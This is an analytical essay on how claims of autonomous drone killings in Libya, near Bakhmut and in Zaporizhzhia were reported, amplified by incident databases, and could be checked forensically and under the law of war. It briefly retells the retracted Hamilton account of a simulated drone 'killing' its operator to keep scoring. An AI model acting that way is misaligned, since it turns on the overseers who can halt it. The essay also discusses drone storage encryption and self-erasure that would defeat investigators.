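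In Military Africa's (2021) retelling, the Kargu-2 had "targeted, hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers". That sentence expresses no doubt and includes a death toll of one, which the panel never gave. The Observer (Uganda)'s *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* cited the UN report for "so-called swarm attacks" and for the first successful attack by AI-equipped drones. Paragraph 63 of the report doesn't mention a swarm or describe any attack as the first. The retellings removed qualifiers and added details that made the story sound better documented than it was.

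Some journalists reported the claim more carefully. The New York Times kept the doubt in its headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), and noted that the report did not mention casualties. It also quoted Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who pointed out that the panel had not explained how independently the drone acted or how much control people had over it.

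### Diplomatic and academic use

UNIDIR's research is meant to inform talks such as CCW review conferences. In mid-2021, six months before one of these conferences, it published an article that asked whether the Libyan drones had crossed the threshold into autonomous warfare and answered, "It's impossible to say". But the article began by stating as fact that government forces had used Kargu-2s "to strike a column" of retreating troops, which reduced several weeks of attacks to a single strike.

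It then drew lessons from that strike. It argued that the drones would have failed unpredictably and, in such a complex setting, "constantly". It called their use despite these likely problems "proof" that people will deploy the technology before it is ready. Machine vision in 2020 may well have been that unreliable. But the panel had recorded no failures of the Kargu-2, so the argument rests on general knowledge about such software rather than on evidence from Libya.

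Lawyers were more careful. The Lieber Institute article refers to "a possible use" of autonomous weapons. Rešlová, in a teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook, introduced a weapon that "might have been deployed in Libya, where it targeted fleeing fighters". The word "might" qualifies the deployment but not the targeting, though a notice at the top warns that the facts in these cases may not be proven. That is enough for teaching, since students can use assumed facts to discuss whether a drone could recognise a surrendering soldier. It becomes a problem if someone later cites the case as evidence that the attack happened.

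### Bakhmut: one interview becomes a confirmation

The Bakhmut claim had a named source from the start, so readers could easily see how much depended on Kokhanovskyy. New Scientist still ran the headline "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time" on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute, one of whose professors commented in the article, listed it under the same headline (2026), but the text below was more cautious. It attributed the account to "a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry" and mentioned a test but no deaths.

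Two days later, Small Wars Journal wrote that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, then added "If true" a few lines later. Joe Wilkins's article for the website Futurism, *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, announced the "first confirmed death" by such a weapon but ended with "if Kokhanovskyy is to be believed". Confirmation normally requires a second source, but here the claim and its confirmation came from the same interview. Wilkins also wrote that Kokhanovskyy "admitted" the killings, which suggests reluctance, though Kokhanovskyy had told the story at a press event. The Futurism article also mentioned one quadcopter instead of ten.

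In August the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* attributed the story to "an official quoted in New Scientist magazine". Kokhanovskyy runs a company, so calling him an official made the claim appear to have the backing of a government whose own officials had broadly contradicted it. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at Cal Poly, told the newspaper that the test was "the Rubicon moment" if one had to put a date on it.

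On 13 November, days before the CCW's next review conference, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) urged states to negotiate a treaty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He wrote that ten drones had killed "at least two combatants", "probably for the first time". Kokhanovskyy had said "a couple of soldiers", which Small Wars Journal had changed to two. "At least" makes the figure sound like the minimum from a count. The only remaining hedge, "probably", applies to whether these were the first such deaths, but the real doubt is whether the drones killed the men at all. Castellanos-Jankiewicz later argues that when a drone flies without a link, "it becomes impossible to verify what the drones saw or targeted", which is largely right and well illustrated by Bakhmut.

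### What the OECD monitor does with a news story

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Bakhmut, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, is labelled as AI-generated and describes the test as "the first confirmed instance of AI systems causing human deaths in combat".

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how such entries are produced. A news-monitoring platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to be about the same event. A small language model discards groups that have nothing to do with AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title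 and summary from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the articles' claims, and the published procedure has no step at which a person does so.

The definitions make the problem worse. An incident is an event in which AI leads to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. Neither category fits an untested allegation of harm. Kokhanovskyy described deaths, so the software classified his account as an incident, with the explanation that AI had "directly led to injury or death".

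Taking the most common label does not help, because the labels show how articles categorize the story, not whether it is true. The articles are also rarely independent. If one independent witness would double the odds that a claim is true, ten would multiply the odds by about a thousand, but ten articles about the same interview would still only double them.

The monitor has two entries for the Zaporizhzhia strike. In the first, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), dated 24 August, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". But according to news reports, human operators had sent the drone to that station, and it hit a wall on the way. The second entry, *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), came two weeks later, after the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed concern over "reports"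 of the killings. A few lines below, the software's explanation of its decision omits the word "reports" and has the drones as having "killed civilians". According to the OECD's methodology, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to end up as a separate event, so a count of entries would include this strike twice.

Other entries in the monitor conflict with the claims that Bakhmut was the first case. *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021) reports that fully autonomous drones killed numerous militants in Gaza in May 2021. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes attacks on groups of people, including at markets. If either entry is right, Bakhmut was not the first publicly reported case when New Scientist published its story. The entries might be consistent if Bakhmut was the first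 "confirmed" case, but the monitor has no test for confirmation.

The monitor also applies the term "military AI incident" very broadly. *AI-Enabled KARGU Drone Successfully Destroys Armored Target with Armor-Piercing Warhead* (2024) records a successful test firing as an incident because it damaged property. *UN Condemns US Drone Strike Killing Iranian General Soleimani* (2020) treats an "armed drone" as an AI system without identifying any AI in it.

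### How the AI Incident Database handles Libya

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it before publication. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. One source is enough if it supports the essentials. The database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and editors are supposed to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the evidence calls for it. They also prefer primary documents to rewritten news.

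The Libya case is incident 121, "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". The word "Allegedly" is right, and the odd pairing of "Autonomous" with "Remotely Used" preserves the panel's ambiguity. The entry is based on four press reports and does not include the UN report. The page *Tripoli-based government* dates the incident to 27 March 2020, the day of the prime minister's announcement. The panel never gave a date for an attack, but a reader could easily mistake this date for one.

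The database's wording is much better than the OECD monitor's, but its editors cannot inspect a drone or interview a crew either. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the database's incidents by May 2024, and that such registers lack mandatory disclosure and validation. The guide allows editors to attach a later investigation to an entry as a response, but the form has no field to record that nobody has investigated.

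Researchers then build on these entries. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to rate the severity of harm in the database's incidents and suggest causes. The OECD's own *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks their share of coverage over time. As its title indicates, the paper measures media reporting, but readers can easily mistake a chart of media attention for a chart of events, particularly once someone copies it into a presentation.

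### Who benefits from belief or denial

Drone makers can benefit from either belief or disbelief in a claim of autonomous killing. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so it suited him for people to believe such a claim. STM had advertised the same capability, but it suited the company to deny the Libya claim once that claim drew attention to a breach of the arms embargo. UNIDIR considered contractors' boasts about AI roughly as credible as a malign actor's denials.

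Governments at war have similar incentives. Ukraine gains if people believe that a Russian drone selected a petrol station full of civilians as its target, and loses if they believe that Ukrainian forces tested such a weapon first. Andrew Kramer's New York Times report on Zaporizhzhia attributed the identification of the drone to Ukrainian officials. The Insider's retelling of that report opened with "Ukraine has documented the first-ever civilian deaths" of this kind, although it later mentioned other specialists who had examined the wreckage. Ukraine's interest is a reason to want someone else to check its evidence, though it does not make that evidence wrong.

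Campaigners for a ban need examples. When the Libya story broke, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told The New York Times that countries should negotiate a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. The story prompted her comment, but her argument concerned loitering munitions in general and did not depend on a death in Libya.

Doubt is useful to governments that oppose a ban, which Axios said in 2021 included the United States, because it lets them treat the problem as hypothetical. This gives them a motive to encourage doubt, but doing so is not a documented tactic. Belief in a claim could also help them. Jenkins told the Los Angeles Times that people seeking a ban had "basically lost that race" now that the weapons had proved useful in battle, and an opponent of new rules could use that to argue that they are no longer worth pursuing.

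The word "first" attracts the press to these stories. Loitering munitions had been in use for years, and Franke wondered on Twitter why the Libya story had "gotten so much traction". Wilkins's line, "Humanity has officially passed a grim milestone", is a better opening for a news story than a drone manufacturer's account of bodies seen from the air.

### The simulated drone that "killed" its operator

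At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone scored points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade a strike. In his account, the drone "killed" the operator for blocking its strikes. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The society published a summary of the talk, and newspapers around the world reported the story in early June.

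Within about a day, the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

An Air Force denial alone would have been no better evidence than STM's, since the service had an obvious interest in ending the story. The source of the claim settled the matter by withdrawing it and agreeing with the denial. The Air Force was also in a position to know, because the files and staff from a simulation of this sort remain in one organisation. For Libya, the panel never publicly identified who had told it about the programming, and no single body knew what every crew had done. Kokhanovskyy is a named source, but he stands by his story.

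Atherton and McGregor's rules for the AI Incident Database normally exclude thought experiments and errors that stay inside testing, so they would keep out Hamilton's story. The Libya and Bakhmut claims can't be excluded on those grounds because they describe real attacks. These claims stay in the registers until somebody produces evidence, and the people best able to produce it have little reason to do so.

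### The case for acting without proof

There is a good argument for making new rules before these claims are settled. Manufacturers openly advertise weapons that find their own targets, and one of them, the Harpy, is decades old. Whether states should restrict such weapons depends on what the weapons can do and how armies are likely to use them, and the answer would be much the same if every drone over Libya had had a pilot. Waiting for proof would also reward secrecy, because armies could delay a treaty by withholding their logs. UNIDIR took roughly this view in 2021, when it advised against wasting time on whether the Kargu-2 was truly autonomous and wanted states to proceed with the rules.

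This is persuasive as a reason to regulate, but people who accept it should base their case on the capability and say that the killings are unproven. Castellanos-Jankiewicz could have made nearly all of his legal argument without asserting that drones killed two soldiers near Bakhmut.

The content of the rules depends on facts that only a tested case can supply. A negotiator deciding how large an area a weapon may search, and for how long, would want to know how often the software picks the wrong target. Ten drones near Bakhmut could have provided a little evidence on that. But Kokhanovskyy's account gives only what the drones supposedly hit, and once people call the killings confirmed, they have less reason to ask him for the video and the mission files.

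Repetition also makes good evidence harder to recognise. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's opening paragraph cites the soldiers near Bakhmut and the civilians in Zaporizhzhia in the same sentence, as two examples of what machines have already done. The evidence for Bakhmut was still one man's account, whereas specialists had taken apart the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer and read its contents.

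## The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia and what wreckage can prove

Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, throughout 6 July 2026. According to IRTAFax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, Ukrainian forces brought down 58 drones over the city in 24 hours. The downed drones included Molniyas, small fixed-wing attack drones that Russia builds from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam.

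About six Molniyas flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Early reports gave different casualty counts. IRTAFax reported one woman dead and ten people injured. Priamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported two dead and nine injured, and quoted the head of the regional administration, Ivan Fedorov, who said the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars. Drones hit more than one station that day, so an investigator would have to confirm that the same drone caused the casualties, damaged the wall and left the recovered parts.

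Neither report discussed how the drone had found its target, although Ukrainians had already heard warnings about autonomous Molniyas. On 3 July, Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* relayed a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised the defence minister. He said Russia was using them on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, no longer offered protection. He had also asked anyone who found drone parts to report them. This probably helped preserve evidence, but it also meant that the people who examined the wreckage already had a theory about it.

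The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, 49 days after the strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence point by point.

### Radio silence, antennas and cameras

None of the six or so drones was transmitting. A pilot who steers by live video needs a signal from the drone, so the lack of one rules out ordinary radio control, provided the Ukrainian receivers covered the right frequencies.

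Radio silence rules out last-mile autonomy only if the receivers were on for long enough. In IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Viktoria Kovalchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, notes that such a drone can do without its link once the operator has locked on. It might therefore go silent only near the end of its flight. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI* gives the Molniya's top speed as 80 km/h. At that speed, it would take about ten and a half minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front line. A recording would have to cover all of that time, and preferably the launch as well. The length of the Ukrainian recordings isn't public.

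Fibre-optic drones also emit no radio signal, but they carry a bulky spool of cable, which investigators who listed a camera and a computer would presumably have noticed.

The drones also had no antenna for reaching an operator. A missing antenna proves little if the drone has exploded, since the blast could have torn it off. But nobody could have marked a target on a live picture from an intact drone without one, which rules out last-mile autonomy as soldiers normally use it. The drone could still have followed a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

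Investigators have to examine the particular drone, because drones of the same model can differ. Reports on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, conflict. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined, but C-UAS Hub reports that a person can also fly a V2U using its camera. Both may be right if they describe different batches.

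The cameras are the weakest evidence, because a piloted drone needs a camera, and so does one that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images.

### The Nvidia computer

Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer for robotics that Nvidia sells from $249, inside two of the drones. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the Times sent photographs of the hardware to Nvidia, which confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin and said it does not sell them in Russia. Nvidia had no reason to want its product in a Russian weapon, so its confirmation is credible, but it only identifies the part.

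Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence of experiments but much weaker evidence about a particular attack, because the same computer has other uses. UNITED24 Media described a Shahed, a larger attack drone, that carried a Jetson Orin and a radio modem that let Russian operators fly it manually from up to 150 kilometres away. One version of the Molniya carries a small hobby computer and no warhead, because it is used for reconnaissance.

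Markings on a component can help date a weapon, but they don't show how it finds its target. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin module in a Russian S-71M cruise missile. The module's markings showed it was made in March 2025, so the missile can't have been finished earlier. The markings may also help investigators trace the supplier. A manufacturing date could also expose a clumsy forgery, since a module made after an attack can't have been used in it.

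The resemblance to earlier drones is more useful. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) reported that the V2U ran on a Jetson Orin, that Ukrainian intelligence believed it could search for and select targets by itself, and that Russia flew it in groups of two to about six. The Molniyas of 6 July fit this pattern, so it was reasonable to suspect autonomy before anyone had read their software.

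### What the storage held

Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so specialists could open the files on it. They found pictures of terrain, and code that specified the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

A drone could use the terrain pictures to navigate without satellite signals, but they would be just as useful on a preset route. The list of target types is the only evidence that makes it probable, not just possible, that software selected the target. A drone that flies to a stored point and explodes there has no use for such a list, and no operator was connected who could have used it to pick out objects on a screen.

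Even so, the list records only what the software could attack, not whether it had found a tank on 6 July. The drone hit a wall. The Ukrainian explanation is that it had picked its target and failed to get round a building on the way. But it might still have been navigating and not yet selected a target, in which case a navigation error killed three people. Rzeczpospolita describes the drone descending sharply towards the station, which fits a final dive at a tank, but a drone on a preset route may also end its flight in a dive. An operational log of when the software detected a tank, and with what confidence, would settle the matter, but nobody has reported finding one.

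If the recovered program works, investigators could also feed it pictures of the approach to the station and see whether it selects a tank, and from how far away. Pictures of ordinary streets would show what else it might have attacked. The results would be far more informative than a list of categories, and an outside laboratory could repeat the tests.

### Which drone the specialists opened

Meduza attributes the readable files to the minicomputer "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia". However, officials showed the Times two other drones, which had failed to explode, and the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. A storage chip can survive an explosion, so specialists may well have read the files from that drone. Or they may have read files from a similar drone and assumed that the two matched.

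The strength of that assumption depends on which attack the unexploded drones came from. Meduza says they came down during this attack, but Rzeczpospolita says they came from earlier ones. Suppose the group of six had been mixed, with target-selecting software on three drones and a preset route on the other three. If two of the six had failed to explode at random, the chance that both carried the software would be 3/6 × 2/5, or one in five. So two matching duds from the same group would be fairly good evidence about the rest. Duds from earlier attacks would be weaker evidence because the equipment may have changed between attacks; Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in the city since May.

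### The petrol station and the propane tanks

People almost certainly decided to attack petrol stations. Ukrnafta (2026), a Ukrainian oil company, reported Russian Shahed strikes on stations in two other regions that same week, and Gwara Media (2026) reported that V2Us had attacked stations in Kharkiv in May. It is hard to see how the software of individual drones could produce a campaign like this.

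Accounts of the last step differ. Meduza describes an operator who programs a flight to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where the drone then picks something to hit. The Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators programmed it to destroy the propane tanks at a station, and then that they "selected a target category, not a victim".

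Under the chair's reading of paragraph 25, the test is whether people had determined a specific group of targets or only a category. The propane tanks at one petrol station are few and fixed in place. If the crew picked this station from a satellite picture and confined the software to it, they had arguably determined the group, and the software only chose which tank to hit. If the station was only where the search began, and the drone would have attacked any tank it recognised on the way, the crew had set a category. Beskrestnov told an interviewer in September that such drones can work in this second way. He said one can tell the drone which way to fly, show it what a warehouse looks like and have it attack the first one it sees.

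The mission file would show which arrangement the crew used on 6 July, but no copy appears to be public. It should contain the limits of the search area, the point at which the search began and instructions for what to do if no tank came into view. On the available evidence, this type of drone could probably select targets by category, and the software was more likely than not choosing a tank when the drone crashed. It is unclear whether the crew had left the software any choice beyond the tanks at one station.

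The three people who died were standing near a wall that the drone hit by mistake. Neither a person nor the software had chosen them as targets. A human pilot might have seen the building in time, but piloted drones also fly into walls. The deaths are therefore better evidence of how such a weapon can fail than of software deciding to kill someone.

### Who examined the evidence and what Russia said

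The Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage all belong to or work with one side in the war. The Times added some outside checks by photographing two of the modules, having Nvidia identify them, and asking experts for their opinions. One of them, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to the missing antenna and the "pretrained target categories" when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times, but he appears to have been commenting on the published findings.

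This claim has been examined, unlike those about Libya and Bakhmut, though no one outside Ukraine is known to have read the storage independently. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. The Insider's version omits that condition.

CSIS, where Bondar works, had written in April that Russia had "likely" already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and kept developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties". This need not contradict Bondar, because casualties include the wounded. CSIS based its judgement about autonomy on the drones' missing communication parts, onboard computer and behaviour. The Zaporizhzhia evidence also included a readable list of targets and three named victims.

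Ukraine benefits if people believe the claim, but its officials have been fairly open about Ukraine's own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Beskrestnov said both armies were in the early stages of testing such systems in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Officials who wanted only to accuse Russia would probably not have mentioned Ukraine's tests.

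Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) presented Beskrestnov's first warning, on 1 July, as a success for Russia's defence industry. Life.ru receives money from a Russian ministry, but its article isn't an official confirmation, and it came out five days before the strike. Báo Hà Tĩnh reported on 4 July that the Russian defence ministry had not commented on the autonomous Molniya. Outlook India (2026) noted after the Times investigation that there was still no public Russian confirmation, and press coverage of the investigation contains no official denial.

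Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case on the day of the attack for violation of the laws of war combined with murder. No international body appears to have investigated how the drone chose its target. UN human rights monitors publish monthly totals of civilian deaths in Ukraine, such as the 293 for June cited in ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026). The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia belong in the July total, but monitors can count a drone's victims without knowing anything about its software.

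### Anthropic's report on Russian developers

In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group in Russia had used its Claude models to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a system meant to select targets, with "person" as one of the target classes, and order a detonation without a human. The developers had trained it on Ukrainian combat footage. Anthropic judged them to be a small freelance team, not part of the Russian state.

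Anthropic's description of the case mentions neither Molniyas nor Zaporizhzhia, and there is little reason to connect the case to the strike. The team began this work in mid-May, when by Ukraine's account Russia was already testing autonomous drones over the city, and had got as far as simulations and tests on circuit boards. Its drones were supposed to share information in flight, whereas the drones of 6 July transmitted nothing. The two stories are still easy to confuse. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's article, the words "three civilians" link to a Guardian briefing whose web address refers to Anthropic's finding.

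The case does point to another source of evidence, the records of AI companies whose models help write weapons software. Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered such weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. A company's records may show what the developers asked for, including whether a human was supposed to approve each target, and they survive even if the drone is destroyed. But Anthropic could not verify the team's claims of state funding, and a developer's plans do not show how a crew later used the weapon. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's description of its records.

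### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How people lose or fake it | Can it separate last-mile from full autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The army that controls the crash site | Blast and fire destroy it. Someone could remove an antenna or add a computer | Partly. An intact drone with no receiver or cable had no live operator, but a person may have set its target before launch |
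| Software and mission files | Whoever recovers the storage, and the developer | Encryption or erasure. Someone could add files after the crash | Often. They can show whether the drone searches by category or waits for an operator's mark |
| Operational log | The launching army, or whoever recovers the storage | It burns with the drone. Its owner could edit or withhold it | Yes, if it includes both the last human input and the software's detections |
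| Radio recordings | The defending army's electronic-warfare units | Nobody saves them, or the receiver misses a frequency. Someone could cut off the beginning | Partly. A link that ends late suggests last-mile autonomy, while silence from launch also fits a preset route |
| Video | Bystanders and security cameras, or the launch crew for the drone's own picture | People delete it, crop it or pass off footage of another attack | Only a recording from the control station, which would show an operator marking the target |
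| Crew testimony | The launching army, or the enemy if it has captured the crew | Crews die or protect themselves, and captors may coerce them | Often. A crew knows what it selected, but may not know what the software did afterwards |

No single piece of evidence is likely to be enough, so an investigator has to work by elimination. The first question is whether an operator had a link to the drone at any point and, if so, what the operator last told it to do. If there was no link, the crew may have entered coordinates or a picture of one particular object. If they entered neither, they may still have confined the search to objects they had already identified. The investigator can conclude that the software chose the target in the full sense only if the evidence excludes all of these possibilities.

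The army that holds the crash site usually has the hardware and any surviving files, while the other army has the mission file and the crew. Neither can easily complete the inquiry alone, and each could tamper with the evidence it holds. Unencrypted storage is especially easy to alter, because anyone who can read it can usually write to it as well. For example, someone with a captured drone could add propane tanks to its list of targets.

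As a standard precaution against this, investigators can copy the storage before they examine it and calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. If they give the hash to an outsider straight away, anyone can check later that the files are the same. This doesn't protect against changes made before the copy, so it also helps to compare modules from several drones that different teams recovered. Ukraine has at least two unexploded drones with the module inside, so it could let an outside laboratory compare them.

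### Encryption and self-erasure

Encrypting the drone's storage would have prevented most of the inquiry in Zaporizhzhia. The crew could load the key just before launch, and the drone could keep it only in working memory, which is erased when the power fails. Someone who recovered the computer in perfect condition then could not read the stored data. Ordinary computers can encrypt their storage, so even a very cheap drone could too.

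Software could also erase itself. It might load the list of targets into memory and delete the stored copy after take-off, or wipe everything when it detects a crash. Erasure is less reliable because a sudden impact may cut the power before the deletion finishes, and deleted files can leave traces.

Without the files, investigators would have had radio silence, no antenna, a camera and a general-purpose computer. These are also consistent with a drone that uses terrain images to navigate to a point a person chose. Beskrestnov's experience with similar drones would still have made autonomy plausible, but the case would have been closer to the Kargu-2 case in Libya, where people argued about what the weapon could do.

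An investigator couldn't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, because armies have ordinary reasons for it. It keeps an enemy from copying the software or finding out what it looks for. A defender who knows that a drone searches for propane tanks can cover them or put out decoys. Ukraine may not want to publish the code either, since Russia could then learn which weaknesses the Ukrainians had found. Russia now also knows that Ukrainian specialists read the module, so later batches will probably be harder to open.

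The army that launched the drone could still read encrypted files if it had kept the key and someone recovered the storage. It would also have its own copy of the mission file. But it could publish only the records that cleared its crew and say that the rest had burned. Requiring logs would therefore do little to help an outside investigator unless someone outside that army also had the right to see them.

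## When the law of war requires an investigation

A state must investigate an attack by its own forces when there is reason to suspect that the attack broke the law of war. The duty applies to any kind of weapon and is much older than the drones in Libya and Ukraine.

The duty to investigate comes mainly from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. Each convention lists "grave breaches", such as the wilful killing of a prisoner. States must make these breaches crimes under their own law, search for suspects whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, extended the list to deliberate attacks on civilians and to some indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that are not, or cannot be, aimed at a specific military target.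 The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol. But customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, also requires states to investigate war crimes committed by their own nationals or on their own territory, including in civil wars.

States have more freedom in how they respond to lesser violations, which they must "suppress". *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, explains that this can mean disciplinary proceedings, new regulations or other measures short of a trial. Many mistakes with autonomous weapons would probably be lesser violations. For example, a crew that skips a feasible precaution breaks the law, but no treaty makes that failure a crime in itself.

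In practice, an investigation begins with a report. If the drone in the earlier example hits a village water tanker and kills the driver, the crew may report the mistake or the driver's family may complain. The army then decides whether there are reasonable grounds to look further. The US military sorts such reports into "credible" and "non-credible" and pursues only the credible ones. If the crew may have known that the truck was civilian, the case calls for a criminal investigation. If they seem to have been careless, an administrative investigation is more likely. It establishes the facts, can look into faulty training or procedures, and may lead to discipline without a trial.

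The treaties leave nearly all of this to each state. They set no deadline or standard of proof, and they don't require an army to publish what it finds.

### The 2019 guidelines

The Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for the law of war and human rights, began work on common guidelines in 2014, and the ICRC joined in 2017. The resulting *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* (2019) are not binding. According to the launch notice, the law lacked detail and practice varied widely among states.

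They call for investigations that are independent, impartial, prompt and effective, and that use all feasible means to find out what happened. An officer who approved a strike should not decide whether to investigate it. Independence is harder to arrange when the only people who understand a weapon's software work for the unit that uses it or the company that sold it.

The advice on records matters most for autonomous weapons. An army should document its operations as they happen, in reports and digital logs, so that evidence exists before anyone makes an allegation. A commander on the scene may also have to secure evidence. But the word "feasible" allows a wide exception. Bo and colleagues note that investigators may do without evidence from the scene if the fighting continues or they can't reach the site. A drone that flies behind enemy lines without a radio link will nearly always crash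 in such a place, so the army that launched it could follow the guidelines and never see its log.

### Why the killing of soldiers starts no inquiry

An army may normally kill enemy soldiers, so their deaths normally give no reason to suspect a violation. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) makes no exception to this rule for software. An army could therefore kill a hundred enemy soldiers with a new weapon and never have to establish which of them a person had chosen as targets. It would probably still assess the damage, as many armies do after every strike, but that assessment is meant to show what the strike destroyed and whether it hurt civilians.

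The UN panel described attacks in Libya on supply convoys and retreating troops. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. The panel's paragraph on autonomous weapons does not allege that a Kargu-2 attacked a soldier who was surrendering. If someone had reported such an attack, the Tripoli government or Turkey would have had to investigate, depending on whose crew had launched the drone.

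The only reported victims of the test near Bakhmut were also soldiers, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If he meant this literally, the software would have attacked a farmer as readily as a soldier, and the launch may have been indiscriminate. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if it kills only soldiers. Additional Protocol I requires serious harm to civilians for a grave breach, so Ukraine would have had only the looser duty to suppress a violation. An administrative inquiry into what the unit knew about the area and what the software could tell apart would have met that duty. Kokhanovskyy may well have been exaggerating for journalists, and there may have been no civilians left so close to the front, but his remark is a better reason to investigate than the drones' autonomy.

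The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia were civilians, so the duty to investigate clearly applies there. It falls on Ukraine, where the attack took place, and on Russia, whose forces launched the drone. Ukraine has opened a criminal case, but there is no public sign of a Russian inquiry.

Even in this case, a prosecutor may not need to know what the software did. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose, for example by fuelling army vehicles. If the officers who sent the drones had no reason to believe it served one, they committed a crime whether or not the software chose the propane tanks. A court could convict them without deciding whether the drone was an autonomous weapon, and the claim of an autonomous killing would be no better established.

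### How autonomy complicates an investigation

The software would matter more if the officers argued that the station was a lawful target and that the drone hit the apartment building by accident. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent to attack civilians or knowledge that the attack would cause excessive harm. An officer who knew that the drones sometimes failed to steer around walls and still launched them near apartment buildings was arguably reckless. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction, and Bo and colleagues warn that unpredictable weapons will make this old dispute more important.

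Much therefore depends on what the officer could have foreseen. An investigator would need the weapon's test results and the crew's manual, and would have to understand the software well enough to tell a design defect from negligent use. Critics already accuse armed forces of attributing too many deaths to accidents. That explanation is even easier to give when few people understand how the weapon works.

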